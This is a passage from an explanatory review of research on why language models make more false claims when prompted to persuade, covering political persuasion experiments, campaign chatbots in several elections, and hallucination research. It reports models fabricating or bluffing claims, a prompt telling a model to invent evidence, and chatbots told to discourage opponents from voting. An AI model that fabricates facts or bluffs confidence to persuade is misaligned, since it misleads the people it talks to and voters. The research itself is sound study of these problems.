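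The gain in accuracy most likely came from the choice of conversations. The researchers first removed those held by the weaker models. GPT-4o was the only chatbot in one of the two rounds that supplied the data, so it probably wrote well over half of the examples. It was also the most accurate model in the first experiment, at 85%, compared with 74% for the large Llama and 69% for the small one. The Llama models seem to have picked up some of this accuracy by copying GPT-4o. They may have learned facts, or only habits, such as citing a general trend instead of inventing a percentage.

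Training Llama on different text was enough to reduce its false claims, even though its instructions to persuade stayed the same. That text came in post-training, not pretraining, so the result supports a broad form of the training-data explanation more than the narrow one about errors in web pages and books.

These results also bear on whether a more persuasive model has to be less accurate. The effects of imitation and selection on persuasion were roughly additive. If their effects on accuracy were also additive, a Llama model with both would be about 2.6 points more persuasive and about 2.7 points more accurate than one with neither.

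The researchers gave ten open models of different sizes identical chat training. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used in pretraining, the models became about 1.8 points more persuasive and their accuracy share rose by about five points. The three smallest Qwen models learned from the same amount of text, and their accuracy shares were 40%, 51% and 56% in order of size. The larger ones presumably met as many errors in that text as the smallest did, but they retained more of the correct information. A good part of what small models get wrong while persuading therefore looks like ignorance, which can occur without conflicting goals or false training text.

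### Two versions of GPT-4o

Apart from the effect of the information prompt, the largest change in accuracy was between two versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI released several versions under that name, and the third experiment included those of August 2024 and March 2025. The March version was 3.50 points more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 points lower (76% against 89%).

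Hackenburg and colleagues assume that the two versions are the same size and attribute the difference to post-training. That is plausible, but OpenAI's training methods are not public. Between the two releases, the company could have added newer text, changed the example conversations or rewarded replies that users liked. Adding newer text would fit the training-data explanation. Rewarding replies that users liked would fit the goal-conflict explanation, if users like confident and detailed replies whether or not they are true. The comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

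Under the other prompts, the newer March version made 9.4 claims per conversation, with an accuracy share of 78%. Under the information prompt, the older August version made slightly more claims, 10.9, with an accuracy share of 84%. The newer model was about six percentage points less accurate at a similar number of claims, even though the older one had the prompt that asks for unfamiliar facts. About half of the accuracy gap between the versions seems to remain when they make about the same number of claims. The rest may reflect the newer model generally making more claims.

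### Whether the false claims do the persuading

A model might make false claims under pressure because they persuade people. To test this, the researchers added a condition to the second experiment in which the large Llama model was told to play an "unscrupulous canvasser" and make up evidence whenever this would persuade better than the truth. Its accuracy share was 2.51 points lower than with the ordinary information prompt. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

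The result is evidence against the idea that lying helps these models persuade, but the test was weak. False claims rose by only 2.5 points, so even if they did persuade better, the increase would hardly change average persuasion.

Explicit permission to fabricate should reduce λ, the weight on truth, about as far as a prompt can. If λ had been high before, and the model had been holding back persuasive falsehoods, accuracy should have fallen sharply, but it fell only slightly. The model may have largely ignored the instruction. Or it may already have been inventing nearly as much as it ever would, either because nothing in the ordinary prompt restrained it or because most of its errors were not deliberate in any sense. The study can't settle which explanation is right, because nobody asked the model outside the conversation which of its claims it took to be true.

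The researchers also looked across all their conditions at once. For each experiment they fitted an equation of the form

attitude change = a + b × (all claims) + d × (false claims),

where a, b and d are constants estimated from the data. Since false claims are also part of the total, d measures the effect of replacing a true claim with a false one. A positive d would mean that falsehoods persuade better. In none of the four analyses was d significantly positive. In the third experiment b was 0.31 and d was −0.30, so each additional true claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion and each additional false claim with almost none. In the second experiment d was −0.35, but not reliably different from zero.

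These figures compare conditions, not individual claims, and a model that makes many errors may be less persuasive for other reasons. This probably explains why d was as low as −3.45 in the first round of the first experiment, which included the tiny Qwen models. Even so, the pattern is consistent with the view that falsehoods are a by-product. Whatever makes the models persuasive also brings in false claims along with true ones, and the false claims do not seem to contribute more than their share to the persuasion.

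For a final estimate the researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations that combined the most persuasive settings. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for conversations in general. They contained 22.5 claims each, of which 30.0% were false, and the overall averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. In round numbers:

22.5 × 0.300 ≈ 6.8 false claims per conversation, against

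5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9.

(In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported 22.1 claims and 29.7%, or about 6.6 false claims.) A person in one of the most persuasive conversations therefore saw about seven times as many false claims as usual, and about three times as many true ones. If the error rate had stayed at 16.0%, 22.5 claims would have included 3.6 false ones. So a little under half of the roughly six extra false claims come from the greater number of claims, and the rest come from the higher error rate.

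### Newer models against expert persuaders

The models in the *Science* study date from May 2025 or earlier. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier large studies for stopping at GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta, and compares the persuasiveness of newer models with that of campaign advertisements. This comparison does not show whether the newer models still lose accuracy when they persuade better.

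A follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific users to professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. On political issues, the AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. None of the 275 people tested in the first set of comparisons beat the AI average by more than chance would explain.

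This time the researchers did check accuracy, again by extracting claims and searching the web. They report that it varied widely, with some models more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less. Superhuman persuasion therefore doesn't require a large loss of accuracy, at least relative to what people say in the same position. But the experiments don't show whether pressing one of these newer models harder to persuade still makes it less accurate, because every AI system in the political conversations had the information prompt and there was no condition with less pressure for comparison.

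One condition changed the number of claims while keeping the models and their goal the same. The researchers slowed the AI systems down and limited their messages to about 50 words, the same length as the debaters' messages. The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, which left the AI level with debaters who had practised against it. Comparing accuracy between the two conditions would directly test whether models make a larger share of false claims when they have to make more claims overall, but the main text compares the conditions only on persuasion and on how people rated the conversation.

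The expert study adds to the evidence that false claims are a by-product, since neither it nor the earlier study found that inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for only 75%. If only accurate claims persuaded people, the second figure should have been higher. The two studies' results differ slightly, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion in the expert study, whereas inaccurate claims seemed to add almost nothing in the third experiment of 2025.

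Listeners' ratings suggest that they had trouble telling false claims from true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with how strongly the listener felt that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as closely associated as true ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. A reward based on how much such listeners changed their minds would give a model almost no reason to prefer a true claim to an equally convincing false one. In the score S = P + λA, a developer who set λ to zero therefore couldn't rely on P to fall whenever accuracy did.

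## Chatbots campaigning in the United States, Canada and Poland

Lin and colleagues kept the goal fixed and varied the side the chatbot argued for, whereas the British experiments varied the pressure to persuade. If false claims came from the goal alone, chatbots on the two sides should have been about equally accurate. In the American presidential election, their accuracy scores differed by 22.5 points on a 100-point scale. The gap was much smaller in Canada and Poland, and there was no reliable gap for the Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

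### Four campaigns

In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans each picked the policy issue, or the personal quality in a candidate, that mattered most to them. They wrote a few sentences about it and about how Harris and Trump compared. Each then discussed it over three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to support Harris or Trump. One part of the chatbot's software decided whether to search the web, a second ran the search, and a third wrote the message using the results. Waldron reports that in conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump.

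The team ran similar experiments before two national elections in 2025, with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the Canadian chatbots argued for the Liberal leader Mark Carney or the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre. The Polish ones argued for Rafał Trzaskowski of the centrist-liberal Civic Coalition or Karol Nawrocki, the candidate of the right-wing Law and Justice party. The Canadian chatbots ran on GPT, DeepSeek or Llama, and the Polish ones on GPT or DeepSeek. In both countries, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The Massachusetts experiment was smaller, with 501 people.

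In the three elections, the standard prompt told the chatbot to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based". Vargiu and Nai describe this as an instruction to remain truthful. Lin and colleagues at first called it an instruction to be accurate, but changed their description to "fact-based" because it was more precise, according to the peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. The prompt was weaker than an explicit order to use only accurate information, because a chatbot can build its whole case on statistics and still get them wrong.

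Telling the chatbot to stick to facts may have had little effect on accuracy. The Massachusetts prompt did not include that instruction and asked the chatbot to be "maximally persuasive", yet the median accuracy score there was 90 out of 100. In Poland, accuracy fell by only 1.1 points when the prompt stated the goal but left out all advice on how to persuade, including the word "fact-based". That version also left out the request for compelling arguments, and because that request might have lowered accuracy, the comparison does not isolate the effect of telling a chatbot to stick to facts.

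### The size of the gap

A Perplexity model with web access scored the accuracy of the chatbots' messages. The results are average scores for messages, so they are not comparable with the British percentages, which are based on individual claims. Lin and colleagues did not plan the accuracy analyses in advance and label them post hoc.

The table shows how many points higher the chatbot for the left-leaning candidate scored. The rows for single messages and for the changed prompts were calculated from the regression coefficients in the study's supplement.

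| Campaign | Messages scored | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| United States | All | 22.5 |
| United States | First message only | about 35 |
| United States | Fourth message only | about 9 |
| United States, 12 other models | First message only | 48.7 |
| Canada, standard prompt | All | 2.9 with GPT, 2.2 across three models |
| Canada, facts forbidden | All | 7.2 |
| Poland, standard prompt | All | 6.3 |
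| Poland, facts forbidden | All | 5.2 |
| Poland, no advice on how to persuade | All | 7.0 |
| Poland, no tailoring to the voter | All | 11.7 |
| Massachusetts ballot measure (for and against) | All | about 1, not distinguishable from zero |

The accuracy gap between arguing for the left and arguing for the right varied widely, even within one family of models. With DeepSeek it was about 2 points in Canada and 5 in Poland, while 12 models, including one from DeepSeek, together showed a gap of almost 49 points over Harris and Trump. If the models had learned a general slant against the right, the gap should have been similar everywhere. In Massachusetts, arguing against legalizing psychedelics, broadly the more right-leaning position, did not make the chatbot less accurate. The American gap must therefore have a narrower cause, which may lie in American politics or in these two candidates.

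A slant in the training text could be specific to one country's politics. Models learn from a great deal of English text about American politics, much of it fiercely partisan. Their training text includes far less about Canadian or Polish politics, and the Polish chatbots also wrote in Polish. The chatbots' instructions differed too. The American chatbots had a second task of encouraging their candidate's supporters to vote and discouraging opponents from voting. The researchers dropped the instruction to discourage voting in Canada and Poland.

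The gap also depended on the prompt. One group of Polish chatbots had to make a general case for their candidate, without tailoring it to the voter's concerns, and their gap was almost twice the standard one. Both groups had the same models, candidates and training text. A slant in that text therefore can't alone determine the size of the gap, which also depends on what the chatbot talks about.

### Improvement during the conversation

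In the American experiment, accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 points from each message to the next. Nearly all of the improvement came from the pro-Trump chatbot. If t is the number of messages the chatbot has already sent, the fitted scores are roughly

pro-Harris: 88.0 + 1.2t

pro-Trump: 53.4 + 9.9t.

In the first message, where t = 0, the scores are 88 and 53. By the fourth they are about 92 and 83.

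The less accurate side improved fastest, whereas it should have declined fastest if the chatbots had been running out of true facts. The pro-Trump chatbot evidently had accurate things to say in its fourth message that it had not used in its first. However, the scores do not show how many claims each message contained, so the later messages may have scored better because they contained fewer claims.

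It is unclear why the first messages were so poor. The chatbot may have been constrained by having to start with whatever the voter had raised. For example, if a Harris supporter had just written that honesty mattered most and that Trump had none, the chatbot had to answer that before moving on. First messages about policy scored about 8 points higher than first messages about personal qualities, which fits this explanation, but Lin and colleagues did not test it.

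The low scores at the start also help to explain the gap of 48.7 points in the test of 12 more models. A referee had asked whether the American result would hold for other models, so the team had each of the 12 write one reply to each of 400 participants' opening texts. The gap was in the same direction across these models, which came from several companies, so one company's post-training is unlikely to be the cause. Because the models wrote only one reply, the fair comparison is with the gap of about 35 points in the original chatbots' first messages. The 12 models might also have narrowed the gap in a full conversation.

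The original system scored 66 on average for its opening replies, better than any of the 12 models. The best of them, Qwen2.5-72b, scored 62, and the worst, Llama 3.3, scored 38. GPT-4o, which was part of the original system, scored 54 on its own. The 12 models probably replied without searching the web. If so, access to current pages may have raised GPT-4o's score by about 12 points, although the two versions of GPT-4o may not have been identical. A gain like this is what the training-data explanation predicts when researchers give a model facts it lacks.

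### Text written by partisans

404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* also includes Pennycook's comparison with what people share on social media, and applies it to party elites as well as laypeople.

The evidence about people is strong, at least for the United States. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied Twitter users around the 2020 election and found that those who had used a pro-Trump hashtag shared far more links to low-quality news sites than those who had used a pro-Biden one. They found the same difference when politically balanced groups of laypeople rated the sites, and when only Republicans did, so the result does not depend on professional fact-checkers, who usually rate the sites in such research and who critics say may lean left.

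Renault, Mosleh and Rand answered the objection differently in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (2025). They used Community Notes, which lets users of X (formerly Twitter) propose corrections to posts. A correction needs support from people with differing views. Users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, and Republicans were not noticeably overrepresented on the site. Rand co-wrote both of these studies and the *Nature* study, so the three are not fully independent, but other groups have reported similar patterns.

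Language models learn from available text, so the supply of false stories matters more for the training-data explanation than people's reasons for sharing them. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* cites a finding that over 90% of articles from "fake news" sites before the 2016 election favoured Trump. *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation* (Rao, Morstatter and Lerman, 2022) found that conservatives discussing Covid-19 on Twitter were more likely both to see and to share misinformation. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* compared seven social media platforms and found that users of more right-leaning platforms shared lower-quality news (r = −0.93).

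Differences between countries may be the best argument for this explanation. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* found that 11.3% of the links posted by Republican politicians between 2020 and 2022 led to untrustworthy sites, compared with 0.3% for Democrats. The United States stood out from Germany and the United Kingdom, the other countries in the study. The study did not cover Canada or Poland, but if right-leaning text there is also more reliable than its American equivalent, models that learned from it should show a smaller gap in those two countries, as they did.

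The links politicians share are only indirect evidence of why chatbots make misleading claims. Developers filter their training text before using it, and the chatbots' errors don't look much like the falsehoods in these studies. Lin and colleagues print several low-scoring passages from the pro-Trump chatbot, and none repeats a well-known false story. In one, the chatbot credited Trump's tax reforms and focus on job creation with substantial economic growth. The checking model gave it 25 out of 100, because much of the growth continued a trend that began under Obama. A model could have learned this ordinary campaign rhetoric by imitating speeches and advertisements, without reading any fake news.

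Poorer sources can make a chatbot less accurate even when it has no candidate to promote. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes a later experiment that gave people a left-leaning or a right-leaning chatbot that judged whether news headlines were true, each limited to its own list of websites. Both judged most headlines correctly, but the right-leaning one was slightly less accurate in both of the paper's studies. The accuracy of each depended partly on its websites. The difference was small, perhaps because the researchers also made each chatbot consult a fact-checking site where possible. The chatbots read these pages while answering, so the result is better evidence about web search than about training text. The American campaign chatbots also searched the web, and some of their errors may have come from the pages they found.

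### Candidates who are harder to defend

The weak-case explanation fits the uneven gaps more easily than a general slant does, because it concerns particular candidates. If it is right, the gap should vary between pairs of candidates and disappear on issues where both sides have plenty of evidence. It also fits the test with 12 models, in which replies about personal qualities were less accurate than replies about policy, and the drop was about 9 points larger when the chatbot was defending Trump. In one conversation from the original experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot called his firmness amid controversy "a true manifestation of integrity". The checking model gave that passage 0 out of 100, on the grounds that it ignored well-documented dishonesty.

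Two results count against a simple version of this explanation. The pro-Trump chatbot improved from 53 to 83, although the case for Trump did not become any stronger during the conversation. In Poland, the chatbots that did not tailor their messages could choose their own topics, so one with a weak case could have kept to its candidate's strongest points. Yet accuracy fell by about 4 points for Nawrocki and rose by about 1 for Trzaskowski.

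Thin coverage in the training text may explain the Polish result better. Trzaskowski had been mayor of Warsaw since 2018 and had already run for president once. Nawrocki had never held elected office, and Law and Justice backed him only in late 2024. When a voter hadn't asked a question, the chatbot had to describe him from its training text, which probably contained little about him. This explanation doesn't fit the United States. Few people have been written about as much as Trump, and Harris had far less coverage as a presidential candidate. Meta released Llama 3.1, one of the 12 models, the week she entered the race. If thin coverage were the main cause, the pro-Harris chatbots should have made more errors than the pro-Trump ones.

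A goal conflict could not have produced the gap by itself, because both sides had the same goal, but it could have widened a gap that had another cause. Suppose the weight on truth, λ, was low for every chatbot. This would do little harm to a chatbot's accuracy if its most persuasive claims were true, but a lot if they were false. The pro-Harris scores began at 88, so the goal of persuading can have lowered them by at most 12 points, and by less if any of the errors had other causes.

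In their replies to the referees, Lin and colleagues report no association between accuracy and persuasion. The pro-Trump chatbot was less accurate than the pro-Harris one and, if anything, less persuasive, and conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than those about personal qualities. The researchers add that they did not assign accuracy at random, so these comparisons cannot show how a false claim affects a listener. One referee had suggested deliberately adding or removing misinformation, which they left for future work.

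Two comparisons would show how much of the gap is due to the candidates. The researchers could have given the same models the neutral goal of explaining the case for each candidate. They could also have had human canvassers argue for each candidate and scored their messages the same way. If canvassers for Trump had also scored 22 points lower than canvassers for Harris, the models' training could explain little of the gap.

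### The automated fact-checker

All of these figures depend on the Perplexity model that gave the scores. Lin and colleagues tested it on 207 news articles that a Facebook algorithm had flagged for fact-checking and that three professional fact-checkers had already rated. The correlation of 0.79 given earlier is between the model's ratings and the fact-checkers' average. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.62, but this is not directly comparable with 0.79 because an average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's. The model's average correlation with each fact-checker, 0.69, is a fairer comparison. By that measure, the model agreed with the fact-checkers slightly better than they agreed with each other.

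This shows that the model can tell accurate news from inaccurate news, but it leaves three doubts. The validation used a different Perplexity model (Sonar Pro) from the one that scored the chatbots (Sonar Huge). Fact-checkers had probably published reviews of some of the 207 articles, which a model with web access could find, whereas nobody had checked what a chatbot wrote to a single voter. A high correlation also doesn't rule out political bias, because a checker could take 10 points off every right-leaning article and still rank most of the articles correctly.

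The researchers ran a second test for bias in the model that checked the chatbots' statements. They showed 80 of the statements, with the model's evaluations, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, and about 20 people judged each one. On a scale from 1 to 6, agreement with the evaluations averaged 4.37. The average for every statement was above the midpoint of 3.5, and the lowest was 3.63. Lin and colleagues conclude that bias in the checker cannot explain the gap.

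That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. The participants saw the model's verdict before giving their own opinion, and people tend to go along with a confident verdict on something they have not looked into. Averaging the two parties' opinions could also hide a disagreement, since strong agreement from Democrats could outweigh doubts among Republicans. A more convincing test would have both groups score the statements without seeing the model's verdicts, and then compare the results.

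The Canadian results are better evidence against a uniform bias, in which the checker marked down every right-leaning message by the same amount. That amount could hardly have been more than the 2 or 3 points seen in Canada, unless the pro-Poilievre chatbot was really the more accurate of the two. A uniform bias therefore can't explain a gap of 22.5 points. A bias specific to Trump still could, for instance if the pages the checker found were unusually critical of him.

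In Canada, one group of chatbots was instructed to persuade without facts, evidence or reasoned argument. Their accuracy scores were 4.7 points lower, although they should have been higher if errors come from making too many factual claims. In Poland, the same instruction made no significant difference to accuracy.

Accuracy is hard to define for messages with so few facts. One compared Carney to a captain steering a ship through rough water, and then to a gardener. A referee found the prompt confusing and asked what such a chatbot could meaningfully say. Lin and colleagues replied that the prompt had worked as intended, because the chatbots almost stopped using facts and told more stories. But the gap in accuracy scores between the two Canadian sides grew from about 2 points to about 7, even though the messages contained few facts to get wrong. The checker may have been responding to something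 other than accuracy, such as how generous the praise sounded. The gap did not grow in Poland, so the Canadian result is only a reason to suspect this.

In the published examples, the checker treated omissions inconsistently. It gave the pro-Trump chatbot 75 out of 100 for a passage on his promises to protect Social Security and Medicare, partly because the passage left out his earlier openness to cuts. It gave the pro-Harris chatbot 100 for a passage that blamed Trump's policies for the return of a 160-year-old abortion ban in Arizona. That passage did not mention that Arizona had voted to repeal the ban in May 2024, months before the experiment. These two examples show that a score can depend on which omissions the checker detects, but they are far too few to establish a bias.

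A referee asked whether statements about a candidate's character can be fact-checked. Lin and colleagues answered that these statements rest on factual claims that are inaccurate, "or at least could be interpreted as such". Such interpretation may account for part of the American gap, which was widest in conversations about personal qualities. To settle the question, people from both parties would have to rescore the messages without knowing the checker's verdicts. The team has published its numerical data but shares the conversations only on request, because others could use them to train more persuasive models.

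## Falsehoods that models learn from text

Every chatbot in the campaign experiments had a candidate to promote, so an error learned from its training text would look the same as one caused by its goal. Experiments in which models only answer questions or write summaries give more independent support to the training-data explanation. Models make false claims in these experiments too, and researchers can sometimes trace the claims to the training text.

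### Questions that people often get wrong

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. Examples include whether coughing can stop a heart attack and what happens if you smash a mirror. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

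Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Lin, Hilton and Evans call answers like the second imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are probable given the training text. A larger model predicts that text better, so it should repeat more of the misconceptions in it.

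Something else about the questions might have caused the large models' errors, particularly since the researchers had discarded many questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. To test this, they turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, and larger models did better on these versions. On the original questions, larger models also did worse within the GPT-Neo/J family, which the researchers had not used to choose the questions. The decline remained when they paraphrased the questions. These checks are good evidence that many of the errors came from misconceptions in the training text.

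The decline in truthfulness with model size did not last. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites a follow-up in which truthfulness rose again beyond a certain size. That follow-up, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), found similar reversals on six of eleven tasks that a prize competition had collected because larger models did worse on them. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* describes the decline as a pattern in models like GPT-3 when the benchmark first came out. It also replaces the benchmark's multiple-choice version, in which a model could sometimes find the right answer by picking the odd one out. Models scored about the same on the old and new versions.

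The British persuasion experiments don't show the 2021 pattern either, since the larger models there were more accurate.

### Errors from accurate text

A model can make false claims even if every statement in its training text is true, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified setting.

They start by dividing all plausible statements into a valid set V and a set of errors E, and then imagine a test. Half of its statements come from the training distribution and half are random errors, and the task is to say which are valid. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues show that

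error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration in the model's probabilities. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A model that can't distinguish certain truths from falsehoods will therefore write some of the falsehoods.

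Birthdays are the standard example. No pattern connects a person's name to a date, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't read. To estimate how many such facts the model will be missing, the proof uses an idea from Alan Turing: the share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With 100 million training examples, 364 wrong dates for each person and δ = 0, the lower bound is

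0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln 10⁸)/√10⁸ ≈ 0.18.

These errors are fabricated claims, not learned falsehoods. *Innovation* (2026) explains the difference using Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, from which this argument developed. In that framework, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce, so a model that repeats a false rumour from those documents isn't hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues treat errors in the text as a separate factor, "garbage in, garbage out", and expect them to raise the error rate further. They also say that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

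The argument about rare facts may also explain the largest accuracy losses in the British study. The information prompt called for unfamiliar facts, which often appear in few documents. Accuracy could therefore fall even if truthfulness had the same priority in the model as before. Asking the model for equally obscure facts without asking it to persuade would test this.

### Why models guess instead of stopping

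A model that said "I don't know" whenever it lacked a fact would avoid these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for expressing uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Developers who train models to do well on such tests may therefore train them to present guesses as facts.

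Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if c is above t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model that is 80% confident expects to lose a point by answering. The version published in *Nature* in May 2026 puts this part of the argument in its title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

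When a model bluffs to cover for a missing fact, it is hard to separate the effects of data and goals. The missing fact is a fault in the data, but whether the model bluffs depends on what training rewarded. Test scores don't reward persuasion, so a model could learn to bluff before anyone asks it to persuade.

A wish to persuade would add a second reason to guess. Suppose that a claim has persuasive value v, and that the speaker also scores truth with the penalty above, at weight λ. The claim is worth making if

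v + λ(c − t)/(1 − t) > 0, or equivalently if c > t − v(1 − t)/λ.

With t = 0.9 and λ = 1, the speaker needs 90% confidence to make a claim with no persuasive value, but only 40% when v = 5. The same gap in the training text would lead the model to make more false claims when persuading than when explaining.

### Truthful and untruthful speakers

A model told to persuade might also become less accurate because it imitates people who persuade. Joshi and colleagues describe a possible mechanism. They suggest that truthful writers resemble one another, in style and in what they assert, and that a model learns to recognise such groups from its training text. It infers from the context what kind of speaker is talking and continues in character. They call a group's shared character a "persona".

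Their first evidence came from Alpaca, a model that researchers had trained to follow instructions. A simple classifier could predict whether Alpaca would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully, using only the model's internal activations as it read the question. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was about 65%, which is better than chance but far from perfect.

Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that had no facts in common with them. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia gave no improvement. Since the training answers could not have taught the model the facts it was tested on, it probably knew many of the correct answers already. But part of the gain may have come from learning to answer "no", which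 is often right in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 31%.

The last experiment controlled the training text completely. Small models learned arithmetic from equations by invented speakers, in which each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one version, some speakers nearly always used the true meanings and others the false ones. The models then extended a speaker's habit to an operator they had never seen that speaker use. Classifiers could also recover both the true and the false answer from a model's activations, whichever speaker it was imitating. In another version, each speaker was truthful about a different set of operators, and the models showed no clear pattern.

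If large models work the same way, a request to persuade might make them write like a campaigner who is careless about facts. Joshi and colleagues did not test this, but researchers could adapt their methods to do so. They could separate the genre from the goal by asking for a neutral summary in the style of a campaign leaflet, and for an encyclopedia-style article meant to change the reader's mind. If the leaflet style lowers accuracy without any persuasive goal, that would support the speaker hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a classifier like the one used on Alpaca should also predict less truthful output once the model has processed a request to persuade, before it makes any claim.

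The arithmetic experiment could provide the clearest confirmation. Researchers would label some speakers as persuaders, and make them unreliable in one model's training text and reliable in another's. If the label lowers accuracy on unfamiliar operators only in the first model, the cause must be what that model learned about persuaders from its text. The Llama models that became more accurate by copying GPT-4o's persuasive conversations are only weak evidence, since they might have learned some facts from them.

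### Political slant in training text and in rewards for truth

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the published training text of three open models and used other language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5% of the pretraining documents had a political leaning. The four pretraining collections had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and the two post-training collections had 4.5 and 6.3.

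They also compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues with the models' positions and found an average correlation of 0.88. As Ceron and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that each model got its views from its own training text. The pretraining collections correlated with each other at 0.96, so a model would probably match a collection it wasn't trained on almost as well.

These figures measure the political leaning of documents, not their accuracy. They are more relevant to the idea that models know less about one side, but they support it only weakly. A ratio of about two to one is modest, and right-leaning documents still made up between 1.4% and 2.2% of collections that contain hundreds of gigabytes of text or more. That should be plenty for a model to learn the main facts in favour of a well-known candidate. The imbalance alone therefore seems unlikely to explain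 the large American accuracy gap between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots.

Models can also pick up a political slant when developers reward truthfulness. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets of scientific, encyclopedic and everyday facts. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning political statements, each pair on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, usually by a wider margin in larger models. The preference was clear on climate, energy and labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

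The researchers had already removed the little political content they found in the datasets. They also found that simple word patterns mostly could not explain the result for three of the four datasets. They left the cause open. The speaker hypothesis offers one possible explanation, which nobody has tested. If the writers whom a model has learned to treat as truthful also tend to lean left, rewarding the model for sounding like them would favour left-leaning statements.

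The finding suggests a problem with fixing a goal conflict by giving truth more weight. In the score S = P + λA, a developer has to estimate the accuracy A. If the estimate comes from a reward model like these, a larger λ would penalise some right-leaning statements whether or not they were false. But many of the statements that Fulay and colleagues used were opinions, which have no clear truth value, so the size of this problem for factual claims is unknown.

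### Changing what a model reads

Correlations between text and behaviour leave the direction of cause uncertain, and to settle it, researchers have to change the text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *State media control influences large language models* by continuing the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. For comparison, they trained other copies on unscripted articles from state-controlled media about the same topics, or on general Chinese web text.

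After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on the other texts had smaller effects. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. No prompt had instructed the model to defend the government, so this is strong evidence that text can change what a model asserts without a persuasive goal. However, Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were, not how accurate they were.

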